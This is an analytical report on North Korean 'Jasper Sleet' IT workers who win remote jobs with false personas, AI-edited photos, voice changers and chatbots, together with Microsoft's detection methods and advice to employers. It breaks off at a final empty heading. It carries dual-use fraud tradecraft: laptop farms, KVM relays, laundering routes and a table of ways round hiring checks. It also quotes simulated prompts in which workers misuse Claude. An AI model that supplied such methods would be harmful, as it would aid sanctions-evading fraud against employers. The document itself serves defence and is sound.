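# Microsoft's 2025 "Jasper Sleet" report on North Korean IT workers using AI

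## The report and the hiring scheme it describes

On 30 June 2025 Microsoft Threat Intelligence, the Microsoft team that tracks state-backed and criminal hackers, published a report on North Koreans who use false identities to get remote technology jobs at foreign companies. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025) describes how the workers operate and advises employers who may have hired one. The analysts wrote that North Korea had deployed thousands of these workers. They found that since 2024 the workers had used AI to alter photographs and identity documents and to polish applications, and had experimented with using it to change their voices. The workers had once concentrated on US companies in technology, critical manufacturing and transport, but now applied to many industries around the world. Microsoft also said it had suspended 3,000 email accounts the workers had created.

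The scheme predates its use of AI. Microsoft has tracked it since at least early 2020, and its main purpose is to make money. According to *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the eleven-government Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, UN member states may not give work permits to people from North Korea (the DPRK) without special approval, and had until December 2019 to send home those earning income on their soil. Programmers can work without a permit by taking remote jobs under borrowed names.

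### What the name covers

Microsoft names hacking groups after weather. According to its naming guide, "Sleet" marks a North Korean origin and "Typhoon" a Chinese one, and an adjective distinguishes groups from the same country. "Storm" followed by four digits is a temporary label for a cluster of activity whose origin or operator analysts cannot yet state with high confidence. Microsoft first tracked Jasper Sleet as Storm-0287.

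Microsoft uses the name "Jasper Sleet" for activity associated with North Korea's remote IT worker programme, and adds only that the workers "likely fall under a particular leadership structure". In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI as Tradecraft* (2026), the Microsoft analyst Greg Schlomer estimated that Jasper Sleet has "somewhere on the order of thousands of operators", working in cells that choose their own tools and follow no common playbook. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which does not use Microsoft's name, traces North Korea's IT workers to several parent bodies, including the defence ministry, the atomic energy ministry and the department that runs the munitions industry. Attributing an action to Jasper Sleet therefore means roughly that somebody in the IT worker programme did it, not that a known unit did.

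Microsoft tracks two other clusters separately from Jasper Sleet, though both also pursue fraudulent employment. In May 2024 it described Moonstone Sleet, formerly Storm-1789, as a group that spreads malware through doctored software and a playable tank game, sets up fake companies, steals from defence firms and in one case demanded a ransom of $6.6 million. Moonstone Sleet also applied for software jobs at real companies, and Microsoft could not tell whether it wanted the wages or access to the companies. The second cluster is Storm-1877, which Microsoft had renamed Coral Sleet by March 2026. Its operators mostly operate on the hiring side of the job market, approaching software developers and trying to get them to run malware, whereas Jasper Sleet workers want the job itself. However, Microsoft's March 2026 article discussed Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet together as North Korean remote IT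 worker activity.

Other security companies group North Korean IT workers differently. The American company CrowdStrike tracks a group it calls Famous Chollima, whose activity overlaps with Jasper Sleet's. *From Deepfakes to Sanctions Violations* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, uses that name and cites CrowdStrike's finding that the number of companies infiltrated by North Koreans rose 220% in twelve months. Microsoft's table of equivalent names lists no CrowdStrike name for Jasper Sleet, so a figure for Famous Chollima can't be assumed to apply to Jasper Sleet.

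### One worker's route to a salary

Pak, a fictional programmer, lives with his team in north-eastern China. The Monitoring Team found one real team of fifteen living in the dormitory of a clothing factory in Dandong. Pak's manager is responsible for the team's earnings and makes sure everyone has identity papers and accounts to receive pay. The quota is at least $10,000 per worker per month.

Pak cannot apply as himself, because a US company that knowingly paid him would risk breaking sanctions law. He needs a persona, a false identity with a name, documents, photographs, a résumé and online accounts. Microsoft found that workers steal the persona's core details (a name, a national identification number, a date of birth), rent them from someone willing, or use services that generate fraudulent identities with documents. They match the persona to the country of the job, so Pak becomes an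 American, "Mark Ellison" of Ohio. Pak puts his own face on Ellison's documents, and workers now use AI for this step.

A facilitator is someone outside North Korea who lends an identity or a bank account, receives laptops or stands in for the worker. At this first step, the facilitator may just rent Pak a name. A real person's name has an advantage over an invented one because anyone who checks it can find existing records.

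Next Pak opens an email account, a LinkedIn page and a profile on GitHub, the site where programmers publish code, all in Ellison's name, and fills the profiles with supposed earlier work. One profile Microsoft reproduced was for a self-described engineer with 13 years of experience. The facilitator can open accounts on freelance job sites and buy a local phone number, which are awkward to arrange from Dandong. Workers often reuse a persona, and they also run several at once. Mandiant, Google's security-research arm, told the Monitoring Team about one worker who in late 2024 operated at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States and used some of them as references for others.

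Microsoft calls the facilitators "witting", but its analysts found Jasper Sleet advertising for them while posing as a remote job candidate looking for a partner to help land a technology job in a competitive market. Someone who answers such an advertisement can probably see that an employer will be misled, but may not know that North Korea is involved.

Once the persona is ready, Pak applies for jobs, tailoring the résumé to each post. He often goes through a staffing or contracting agency, which Microsoft calls the easiest way in. The FBI (2025) also described contract IT work as a common route. Neither explains why, but a likely reason is that the client leaves the vetting to the agency, which earns its fee by filling the post.

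Workers rehearse for the interview from scripts, which include a reason why they must work remotely. If Pak's face or English would give him away, a facilitator can take the interview for him, though voice-changing software may one day make this unnecessary. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), prepared with allied governments and dated 31 July 2026, is the newest official account. It describes a growing use of such proxies, some of whom meet the employer in person to build trust. A facilitator also helps "Ellison" through the online background check, for which Pak submits fake or stolen driving licences, social security cards or passports.

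The company hires Ellison and asks where to send his laptop. Pak gives the facilitator's address. The facilitator usually keeps the laptop in the United States, connected to an American home network, because Pak would lose the job if it came online from Dandong. A home or office where a facilitator keeps many such laptops running is called a laptop farm. The facilitator signs in and installs remote management software, which help desks use to control a computer from elsewhere. Sometimes the workers instead use a KVM device, a small piece of hardware that relays the keyboard, screen and mouse over the internet. Both methods let Pak work from China on a laptop in Ohio. Facilitators also forward some laptops abroad, and the worker must then hide his location by other means.

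From here on Pak does the job, and the work is mostly real. Mandiant found workers building websites, bots and blockchain software for British clients. Some companies told Microsoft that the North Koreans had been among their most talented employees. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that companies can't count on poor work to expose a fraud. A more common sign is that the worker avoids being seen. Pak says his camera is broken or makes some other excuse, and if the company insists on meeting Ellison in person, he pays an accomplice to turn up. Pak may also share the job with others. In the 2026 alert the governments note that workers often operate in teams, so the person a client deals with may change with the time of day.

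Last, the pay has to leave the country. Pak gives the employer a bank account in the facilitator's name, or one that the facilitator opened for him. The facilitator keeps a fee and sends the rest to a foreign account. Pak may instead ask the employer to pay in cryptocurrency or through a money transfer service. Professional launderers then take over. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, a press release of March 2026, names the head of a Vietnamese company who converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans in two years, some of it earned by IT workers. In October the Treasury accused two Russians of similar work. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, reported that one of them had laundered at least $3.5 million since January 2025 for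 a single North Korean company.

Pak keeps little of the money. According to the Monitoring Team, workers owe half their income to their organisation, though the share varies, and the government, partners and superiors take further cuts. A worker may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent, and some end up paying out of their own pockets.

A worker inside North Korea follows the same route but has less room for error. The Monitoring Team judges that he can earn about as much as one abroad, but he depends more on foreign facilitators, both to get the job and to move the pay. Losing one facilitator can therefore end several jobs at once.

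### What the scheme costs others

The harm governments stress most is that the scheme earns money for a sanctioned state. The Monitoring Team reports that the workers' parent bodies spend at least part of the earnings on developing and producing weapons, as well as on domestic building projects and consumer goods. SC Media's *North Korea's IT worker scheme funds Russia's war effort, report finds* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm DTEX traced some of this money, finding $1.97 million in payments that passed through Korea Ryonbong General Corp, a sanctioned defence company, between December 2025 and February 2026. Paying a North Korean worker may also break the law in the United States, Japan and South Korea, even if the employer received the software it ordered.

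The workers also steal data. Developers and administrators have legitimate access to source code, trade secrets and sometimes customer records, so they can copy them without breaking in. Microsoft mentions attempts to access information at two US government agencies. At the Dandong company that housed its team in the factory dormitory, workers who built gambling websites for clients took account details from the sites' databases and sold them. The Treasury adds that workers have in some cases planted malware in company networks.

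The workers can then use stolen data for extortion. WaterISAC's *North Korea IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), written for US water utilities, cites an FBI notice from January 2025 on workers who, after their employers found them out, held code and data hostage until the company met a ransom demand. Some published the code. From late October 2024, Mandiant saw workers make such attempts more often and against larger organisations. Before that, a worker who lost his job tended to recommend one of his other personas for the vacancy. Mandiant suggests that the change may have come about because workers who suspect the company has discovered who they are have no hope of being rehired, and so have less to lose.

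### How many workers, and how much money

The figures in circulation differ a good deal in kind.

| Figure | What it measures | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 300 | US companies that unknowingly employed the workers, 2020–2022 | US government, cited by Microsoft, June 2025 | Count |
| "Thousands" | Workers deployed by North Korea | Microsoft, June 2025 | Estimate |
| 3,000–10,000 | Workers overseas | UN Panel of Experts, 2023, cited by the Monitoring Team | Estimate |
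| 1,000–2,000 | Workers outside North Korea, early 2025 | Monitoring Team, October 2025 | Estimate |
| 450–1,200 | Workers inside North Korea, early 2025 | Monitoring Team, October 2025 | Estimate |
| $350–800 million | Revenue in 2024 | Monitoring Team, October 2025 | Estimate |
| Nearly $800 million | Revenue in 2024 | US Treasury, March 2026 | Estimate |

The report's only count is the 300 companies. That figure is old, and it is a minimum because it leaves out companies that never noticed they had hired these workers. Microsoft writes that the security industry has continued to detect thousands of workers since then, but does not explain how it distinguishes workers from personas. There could be far fewer workers than personas, since one man can run a dozen identities.

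The Monitoring Team estimates that there are 1,000–2,000 workers abroad, well below the UN panel's 2023 estimate of 3,000–10,000, but it calls its figures conservative. One of the team's member governments reports that North Korea has kept increasing the number of IT teams it deploys, though probably in fewer countries, so the gap is not good evidence that the workforce has shrunk. The team says the wide range of estimates shows how hard the workers are to count.

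The Treasury's revenue estimate is the newest official one specific to IT workers. It matches the top of the Monitoring Team's range for the same year, so it is better to quote the range. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) gives a later figure of $450–800 million for 2025, but this covers North Korea's overseas labourers in general, tens of thousands of people, and the report gives no separate figure for IT workers.

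Even the range is hard to reconcile with the team's other numbers. The team estimates that the average overseas IT worker earns $10,000 a month and thinks that those at home may earn about the same. Its headcounts add up to between 1,450 and 3,200 people, who at that rate would bring in roughly $174 million to $384 million a year. Even the higher figure barely reaches the bottom of the range. To reach $800 million, 3,200 workers would each have to earn more than $20,000 a month. The team says some earn up to $100,000 a month, so a minority of high earners could account for the difference. If they don't, either there are more workers than the team has found or the total is lower than the Treasury thinks.

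## How the workers use AI, and what the evidence shows

Most of Microsoft's evidence that the workers alter pictures with AI comes from a public online file repository that its analysts found in October 2024. It held files belonging to a group of North Korean IT workers, including the résumés and email accounts they used to apply for jobs. It also held photographs of people who appeared to be the workers, some original and some altered with AI.

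Other files contained details of the group's accounts on LinkedIn, GitHub, Telegram, Skype and the freelance marketplace Upwork, and of the VPNs and rented servers it connected through. They also included playbooks on stealing identities and on bidding for freelance jobs without alerting the sites. The group recorded what look like payments to facilitators, and kept a tracking sheet of the work done and the money received. In November 2024, Microsoft put the group's earnings at $370,000 or more.

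Files that workers kept for their own use are strong evidence, because nobody wrote them to persuade an outsider. But they come from one group, and Microsoft didn't give the group's size or say how long it took to earn the money. Cells choose their own tools, so another group might work quite differently.

### Swapped faces and polished portraits

Workers can use AI to put their own faces on stolen identity documents. Suppose Mark Ellison, the American whose name Pak uses, is a real man, and Pak has a scan of his driving licence. Pak gives a face-swap program the scan and a picture of himself, and gets back a licence with Ellison's details and Pak's face. A recruiter who compares the licence with the man on the video call now sees the same person in both. The recruiter could detect the forgery by looking up the photograph held by the office that issued the licence, but most employers can't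 do that.

The swap puts Pak's face on the document, so he can appear on camera as himself and needs only a still image. A still is much easier to produce than a live swap because he can make twenty versions and keep the best, while a live swap has to look right in every frame as he turns his head.

Microsoft wrote that the workers "appear to" steal identities and then use tools like Faceswap to put their own pictures on the documents, which it inferred from the repository. It published examples of résumé and profile photographs but no doctored licence or passport, so outsiders can't verify that part from what it published.

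The evidence for the second use of AI, editing photographs, is easier to inspect. A worker starts with an ordinary photograph of himself and uses AI to put himself in a more professional setting. One pair of images that Microsoft reproduced shows what looks like the same man outdoors and then in an office building. Two résumés show different versions of one photograph. The portrait only has to convince a recruiter who looks at it briefly, and a new background also makes it harder to notice that two candidates have the same face. According to Microsoft, some workers used such pictures for several personas. This saves effort, but anyone who compares the two résumés can see the resemblance.

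### Cleaner text and altered voices

The worker gives an AI tool a draft or a job advertisement and gets back a résumé in correct English that fits the post. This gets him past recruiters who treat clumsy grammar as a warning sign. Microsoft reported in June 2025 that its analysts had seen résumés and employee documents become noticeably more polished over time, and it credited AI with the improvement. The report does not show a worker using AI to write one of these documents. AI is the most likely explanation, although a facilitator with good English could produce the same result.

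Voice-changing software alters how a worker sounds, for example by masking an accent. It could help him pass as American in an interview, but it would not help him understand questions or answer them fluently. The evidence for this use is the weakest of the four. Microsoft wrote in the report's introduction that workers had "been utilizing" such software, but in the fuller account later in the report it said they were "experimenting" with it. Microsoft published no recording and gave no example of an interview in which a worker used the software.

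Microsoft said it had not observed "first hand" any use of AI voice and video together. It worried that if workers managed this, they could take interviews themselves and would no longer need facilitators to stand in for them.

### What was new in June 2025

Microsoft had published most of this on its security blog seven months earlier, on 22 November 2024, in a summary of two talks its analysts were giving at CYBERWARCON, a security conference. The summary described the repository, the use of Faceswap on stolen documents and portraits, and the experiments with voice-changing software. It also included the caveat about combined voice and video, with slightly different wording. In 2024 Microsoft wrote that "we do not see" the tactic, while in 2025 it wrote that it had not observed it first hand, which allows that others may have seen it.

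The June 2025 report's main addition on AI was the observation about cleaner résumés. The other new material concerned the scheme itself and how to fight it: the advertisements for facilitators, the 3,000 suspended accounts, the detection system and much longer advice to employers. Microsoft replaced the $370,000 figure with earnings quoted from a US indictment. The report led with AI, but its image evidence was eight months old and came from the same repository.

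### Language models before and after hiring

The June 2025 report was about using AI to get hired. Two months later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) on what North Korean workers had been asking Claude to do. Anthropic had found many of their accounts, starting from public reporting and information that partners shared privately, and it sorted the activity by subject.

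| Subject | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Front-end development (the parts of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
| General programming and scripting | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Back-end development (the server side) | 3% |

Anthropic judged about 80% of the use to be consistent with already having a job, which suggests that the workers used Claude mostly to do their jobs. The three programming categories add up to 90%, so some of the coding was presumably for portfolios or employers' tests. The figures don't measure how common face swaps or altered voices are, because a worker would use other software for those.

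Anthropic illustrated the activity with simulated prompts. In one example, a worker inventing a master's degree from the University of Manchester checks whether the university teaches computer science. He then asks for a career summary in simple English and adds "don't use AI terms and verbs", apparently worried that a recruiter will recognise a chatbot's style. In other prompts, workers ask how to use Outlook or what a colleague meant by "^_^".

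Anthropic drew a much bigger conclusion from such material. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which probably limited how many it could send. Anthropic argued that AI had removed this limit, because people who "do not appear to be able to write code" without Claude were passing technical interviews and holding engineering jobs.

The prompts suggest that some workers were inexperienced in the work they were doing. Someone who has to ask how to check whether a programming language is installed is not an experienced engineer in it. But chatbot logs record only the tasks people wanted help with, not those they managed alone, and good programmers also use AI for routine coding. Anthropic relied on public reporting for its statement that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies, so the logs alone do not connect the weakest users with those jobs. Some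 employers had also told Microsoft that their North Korean hires were among their most talented staff. Those may have been different workers, or the employers may have been impressed by work the AI had produced. Anthropic's evidence supports heavy use of AI better than it supports the "complete dependency" Anthropic described.

In March 2026 Microsoft described similar habits from its own tracking. Jasper Sleet workers asked language models for lists of names that suited a chosen nationality, and for matching email address formats. They had the models extract the required skills from job advertisements, then shaped a persona to fit. Once hired, they used AI to overcome language barriers, answer colleagues more quickly and keep up with their employer's expectations. Microsoft gave "help me respond to this email" as a typical prompt and noted that many ordinary employees use AI in the same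 way. The Jasper Sleet worker, however, wants the recipient to believe in a colleague who doesn't exist. An employer will find that hard to notice because the reply looks like anyone else's AI-assisted email.

Microsoft did not say how many workers used AI in these ways. But two companies looking at different data found much the same uses, which makes the findings more credible.

### Voices, video and human callers

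In March 2026, Microsoft wrote that it had observed Jasper Sleet using voice-changing software during interviews to mask accents, and that this let workers pass as Western candidates. This is a firmer claim than in 2024 and 2025, when Microsoft described the workers as "experimenting" with such software. Microsoft still did not say how many interviews involved the software or how often it failed, so its use may be common or it may have worked only a handful of times.

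The same article is easy to misread as evidence that Jasper Sleet uses deepfakes on live video. Microsoft listed "deepfake video overlays" for concealing accent, gender or nationality among the ways threat actors in general create fake identities. Just below the list, it described Jasper Sleet's familiar use of swapped faces on documents, polished headshots and altered voices, but did not mention live video.

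Later reports of deepfake video concern other North Koreans. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (29 October 2026) compares the country's main hacking groups. According to IntelFusions' summary, *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft saw possible AI-generated voice and video from a group it calls Emerald Sleet. In November the FBI attributed the theft of more than $400 million in cryptocurrency to a North Korea-linked operation that used deepfake video calls, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026).

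Some North Korean operators can therefore fake video well enough to use it in thefts, and IT workers could presumably learn to do the same. A job interview may be harder to fake, though, because a candidate has to hold a conversation, often over several rounds, with people who will keep seeing him if they hire him. A fake call can be over in a minute or two when, as in an older kind of theft that Microsoft described in 2024, the victim joins an online meeting, sees a frozen screen or an error message, and then receives malware disguised as a fix.

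If AI were replacing human stand-ins, cells should need fewer people chosen for their English. Two 2026 investigations into how cells operate give mixed evidence on this. In June the security company Nisos reported on a cell it had infiltrated. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, described the cell as running on "AI interviews" and a laptop farm in the United States. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts uncover another massive North Korean fake IT worker scam network*, wrote, a little more cautiously, that North Koreans were "apparently at the helm". "AI interviews" could mean anything from generated answers to an altered voice, so the phrase doesn't establish that software had taken over the speaking. The cell still needed somebody in the United States to look after the laptops.

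The other investigation, McKenzie's *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (2026), describes a cell with nine active members in the Chinese cities of Shenyang and Dalian. McKenzie used social engineering to get invited to two of the cell's workspaces on Slack, a workplace chat service, and followed a newcomer called Jasmine through her first three weeks. The cell had recruited her as a "caller", someone chosen for spoken English who attends interviews and client meetings while developers do the technical work. Jasmine had no technical skills and had never been to an interview, but within days the cell had booked her to meet a client's chief executive.

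Jasmine belongs to the cell, so she is not the kind of facilitator Microsoft expected AI to make unnecessary. But she does the same job, and in 2026 the cell still thought it worth training a person to do it. The governments that issued the July 2026 alert also saw growing use of proxies in interviews. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*, published in September, reports that the security company Huntress found North Korean applicants using AI tools and proxies together. Some workers may now interview alone with an altered voice, but McKenzie's single cell and these reports are evidence against the idea that AI has already made human stand-ins redundant.

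Jasmine's case also shows how AI can help the stand-in. The cell used ChatGPT to write her persona's biography, including a university, a home address and a five-minute introduction for the interview. The cell also generated employment histories using a fixed prompt that included the rule "No U.S. companies", so that a North American employer would have trouble checking them. With a script like this, a cell can send in someone who speaks well but knows little about software.

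### What AI adds, and whether anyone has measured it

North Koreans were getting these jobs in large numbers before they had modern chatbots. The US government's count of over 300 companies that hired them covers 2020 to 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. AI took over or sped up particular tasks within an established routine, but it still can't receive a laptop at a US address or open a bank account in person.

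Speed could matter a lot, though, because a worker who tailors an application in two minutes instead of an hour can send many more. A worker who runs several personas also has to remember what each has told its employer and how each writes, and IntelFusions lists keeping personas consistent among Jasper Sleet's uses of AI. Anthropic thought it likely that each worker could now hold several jobs at once that would have been impossible without AI. That is plausible, but Anthropic gave no figures for jobs per worker before and after workers began using AI, and some were already running many identities at once in 2024.

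The files McKenzie saw show how hard it is to attribute the scale of the operation to AI. A shared workbook with eight country tabs listed about 1,200 identities, or more than 130 for each active member of the cell. All were women, and nearly all were born between 1995 and 1998. Many of the identities were incomplete, with hundreds of rows containing birthdays but no names, and a spreadsheet can fill a column with dates without AI. The workbook shows that the cell planned in bulk, but the number of personas that got an interview would be more informative.

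The same cell offers some support for Anthropic's claim that workers now take on jobs beyond their training. Two members were billing for work on Okta and Auth0, which companies use to manage logins, and one of them admitted internally that he had no Auth0 experience. A language model would obviously help him. But contractors were overstating their experience long before language models existed, and Jasmine, the least qualified member, was in the cell for her English. If AI had removed the training limit, the number of workers should be rising fast, but the Monitoring Team's headcounts are too rough to show whether it is.

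Microsoft's October 2026 comparison comes closest to measuring AI use. According to IntelFusions' summary, Microsoft placed North Korean groups on a four-stage scale: emerging, expanding, accelerating and operationalized. Jasper Sleet reached the top stage, which means it uses AI throughout its workflow, as did Coral Sleet and a group called Jade Sleet. Microsoft also judged that people still direct the operations and that none is fully autonomous. The ranking measures how widely a group has adopted AI, so a group could reach the top stage without earning more than before.

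Other figures don't isolate the gain from AI either. The $370,000 in the November 2024 post is what one group earned from all its methods combined. The 220% rise in infiltrated companies that CrowdStrike reported coincided with the spread of AI, but a bigger workforce or better detection could also have produced it. Analysts outside the security industry have taken a similar view of the motive but haven't determined the size of the gain. For example, 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) presents AI as the latest in a line of tools that offer the regime a large effect for little money.

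None of these sources compares similar workers with and without AI, or the same workers before and after they adopted it. A freelance site that has identified a few hundred North Korean accounts could in principle make such a comparison by checking how many applications each account sent, and how many led to interviews, in each year from 2021. The site would have to allow for changes in the job market and for the accounts it never caught, but the results would still give a better idea of how much AI helps than counting the tasks workers use it for.

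## How Microsoft detects the workers and what it advises employers

Every persona needs an email address, and Microsoft can close the ones it provides. The 3,000 accounts Microsoft suspended were consumer Outlook and Hotmail accounts, which anyone can open for free. If Pak used one to apply for jobs as Mark Ellison, he lost any recruiter's reply in the inbox, and perhaps also the LinkedIn and GitHub profiles he had registered with that address. A busy team could lose many pending applications this way. Woollacott (2026), in *Fake North Korean IT workers are rampant*, reported that workers with at least 22 personas between them applied for as many as 60 jobs a day.

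But Pak can open another account in minutes, and the workers can replace what they lose. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* describes video evidence that they use identity brokers, rent other people's accounts and run tools to manage many accounts at once. Jeremy Dallman, a senior director at Microsoft's threat intelligence centre, said in a statement to Fortune that after the first 3,000 persona accounts, Microsoft had continued to take down more as it identified them (Gerut, 2025, *Microsoft suspends 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts*).

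The 3,000 accounts may also belong to far fewer than 3,000 workers. Three cells like the one McKenzie infiltrated could have opened them all, one for each identity in their workbooks. Microsoft did not say how many of the accounts belonged to someone who had a job.

### From weak signals to an alert

Microsoft uses a different system to find workers who are already inside a customer's company. It starts from weak signals, which are slightly suspicious but can also come from honest employees. Microsoft's main example is impossible travel, an alert raised when one account signs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. Ellison's account would set it off by signing in from Ohio at 9:00 and from Dandong at 9:40. But an honest employee in Ohio can set off the same alert by switching on a VPN with a server in Asia.

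A machine-learning model combines these signals with what Microsoft already knows about the workers to pick out the accounts most likely to be theirs. Microsoft's analysts then review those accounts. Once they confirm that an account belongs to a North Korean worker, the customer gets a warning in Entra ID Protection, which guards sign-ins. Customers who use Microsoft's Defender XDR security software also get an alert there.

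A hypothetical example shows why the analysts need to review alerts before a company dismisses anyone. Suppose a model checks 100,000 accounts, of which 10 belong to fake workers. It catches 80% of the fake workers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts. That gives 8 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only one flagged account in 126 belongs to a fake worker. If each review takes fifteen minutes, the analysts need about 250 hours to review all 1,008 accounts.

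Combining signals shortens the list of flagged accounts. Suppose a second signal is as accurate as the first and independent of it, and the system flags only accounts that trip both. False alerts fall to about 10, while the system still catches six of the ten workers. But real signals overlap. Someone working on holiday through a VPN may trip the alerts for travel, VPN use and odd hours together, so the actual drop in false alerts would be smaller. Microsoft has published no error rates for its system, so outsiders can't tell how much combining signals improves its results.

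### What a laptop farm hides, and what it doesn't

A laptop farm defeats a simple location check because the laptop signs in from Ohio. Pak triggers the travel alert only if he makes a mistake, such as opening his work email directly from his own computer.

Microsoft tells employers to look for remote management software that appears together with a VPN as soon as a new laptop arrives. It also suggests checking for sign-ins from the IP addresses of known laptop farms and for activity outside colleagues' normal hours. It advises them to block remote management tools they haven't approved and to require multifactor authentication for those they allow. A KVM device is harder to find by looking for software because it works without any program on the laptop.

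The workers have since made some of these signals less useful. According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), they now spread their laptops over more farms, with fewer at each. Fewer accounts therefore share an address, and an employer who recognises one farm finds fewer workers. The workers also increasingly subcontract the job itself to freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries. Microsoft's travel alerts most often involve China or Russia, and an employer who looked only for those countries would miss a freelancer in Nigeria.

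A second Microsoft team found a signal that a laptop farm does not hide. *Microsoft Defender Experts Disrupt Jasper Sleet’s Insider Access Campaign* (Agarwal and Jamodkar, 2025) describes a single device that kept approving sign-ins for several user accounts at one organisation. Each employee should normally approve sign-ins on their own device, so a shared one suggests that one person or team is running several "employees". This signal only helps if the personas work for the same organisation.

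Agarwal and Jamodkar report that the team protected more than 40 organisations and sent over 200 notifications. Neither figure is a count of workers. Customers disabled the accounts of contract staff, but the article does not give the number disabled or the number of notifications that were wrong.

### Signals in recruiting and payroll records

In April 2026 Microsoft published guidance on detecting the workers earlier, using logs from Workday, a widely used human resources service. Companies often let outsiders browse vacancies and apply through Workday, which records each request. Microsoft saw several outside accounts linked to Jasper Sleet make the same recruiting requests in a repeating pattern, apparently to find vacancies and follow up on applications. Honest applicants make these requests too, so Microsoft relied on the repetition across accounts and on IP and email addresses it already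 associated with the group.

The same addresses can turn up again later, so an employer can search for them in interview emails, video meeting records and the log of who signed the offer letter. Microsoft saw new employees set up their payroll details from known Jasper Sleet addresses, and it saw a spike in impossible travel alerts in their first months. Payroll setup is a good place to look because a worker who otherwise stays hidden behind a laptop farm still has to tell the employer where to send the money.

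To use this advice, an employer needs Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps, connected to Workday, and a list of suspicious addresses. Most of the searches Microsoft published require the employer to fill in those addresses, so a company without good intelligence on Jasper Sleet would have few to search for.

### Checks before hiring

Before offering a job, a company can also make the persona harder to maintain. Each check in Microsoft's hiring advice targets a particular weakness in the scheme, but a well-prepared worker can get around most of them.

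| Check | Reason for it | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a real phone number that no other applicant uses | Internet numbers are easy to get from abroad, and a shared number links personas | A facilitator buys a SIM card |
| Compare names, dates, addresses and online profiles | Workers reuse material between personas | AI rewrites the material for each one |
| Speak to references by phone or video | The worker may control the referee's email address | A teammate plays the referee |
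| Ask the candidate to hold an identity document up to the camera | A worker who has only an image of the document has nothing to hold up | A facilitator shows a real one |
| Search for the same persona at other companies | Workers often hold several jobs under one name | The worker uses a new name for each job |
| Require notarised proof of identity | A third party has to check the identity | A facilitator takes part, or the worker forges the paperwork |

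The checks are still worth making because each one uses up some of the worker's time or money, and a facilitator who has to appear in person takes a bigger risk than one who only rents out a name. Microsoft also advises employers to look more closely at people who come through staffing agencies.

Keeping recordings of interviews is one of the more useful suggestions. If a stand-in gets the job for Pak, a manager can later compare the person in the interview with the one who joins the team's calls. IT Pro's *FBI issues guidance for enterprises* reports that the FBI suggests another simple check, asking "soft" questions about where the applicant lives or studied. An applicant can get facts about Ohio from a chatbot but may find it harder to chat naturally about a commute they have never made.

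### How much a video call proves

Microsoft tells employers to see a candidate on camera in several sessions, and to treat camera or microphone trouble that prevents this as a red flag. This works against a worker who won't appear, but does much less against a worker whose own face is on the forged licence or a facilitator who stands in for him. Deepfake detection would catch neither, since both faces are real.

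There is little public evidence that Jasper Sleet uses live face swaps, but the software is easy to get. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, note that an attacker needs only one public photograph and a consumer graphics card. An interviewer may not notice the swap. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, asked people to judge which recorded clips were real. Participants recognised 75% of the genuine videos but only 50% of the deepfakes. They knew to look for fakes, whereas a recruiter is mostly listening to the answers. However, a recruiter can ask the candidate to move, which may expose a face swap.

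Examining a profile photograph more closely probably won't help either. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of how well people spot fake photographs of faces, and in many of them untrained people did little better than guess. In a test of still images by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, people scored at chance while one detection program was 97% accurate. The fakes in that test were wholly invented faces, so the program might do worse on Jasper Sleet's edited photographs of real people.

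Software can detect face swaps well in live video under controlled conditions. Firc and colleagues ran 108 live sessions with six volunteers, who appeared either as themselves or behind a face swap. Their system prompted them to make random gestures, such as turning the head or covering part of the face, and checked the video for signs of manipulation. It wrongly accepted two of the 72 face-swap sessions and wrongly rejected four of the 36 genuine ones. At that rejection rate, an employer would turn away about 20 of every 180 honest candidates. Six volunteers are too few to give a reliable error rate for the general population, but the test is close to what an interviewer would face.

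The results also bear on one of the signs Microsoft lists, that a deepfake tends to fail when an object passes in front of the face. Firc and colleagues measured how well a detector separated real from swapped faces, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It scored 0.988 averaged over all the gestures, compared with 0.878 when people sat still. But against one program, FaceFusion, covering the face lowered the score from 0.910 to 0.840. This may be because the researchers had switched on a setting that keeps hands visible in front of the swapped face, but they did not run the test with it off. An interviewer who asks a candidate to pass a hand across their face could therefore be reassured by a fake that handles it well.

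Hackers can also play recorded video of a real person instead of generating a face. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes how a different North Korean group, the one behind the $400 million in cryptocurrency thefts, plays webcam footage of earlier victims in fake meetings. A recording can't answer an interviewer's questions, so a long interview is a better test than a short call.

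Asking to meet in person may deter a fraud that nobody has detected on screen. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes an applicant in Tokyo who wanted fully remote work and ended the video interview when he heard that he would have to attend in person. Analysts found signs of synthetic video only afterwards, and someone later matched the résumé to a real executive, so the employer avoided a bad hire without having to judge the video. This is a single case, however, and North Korean workers sometimes send a proxy to a meeting.

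### Responding to a suspected worker

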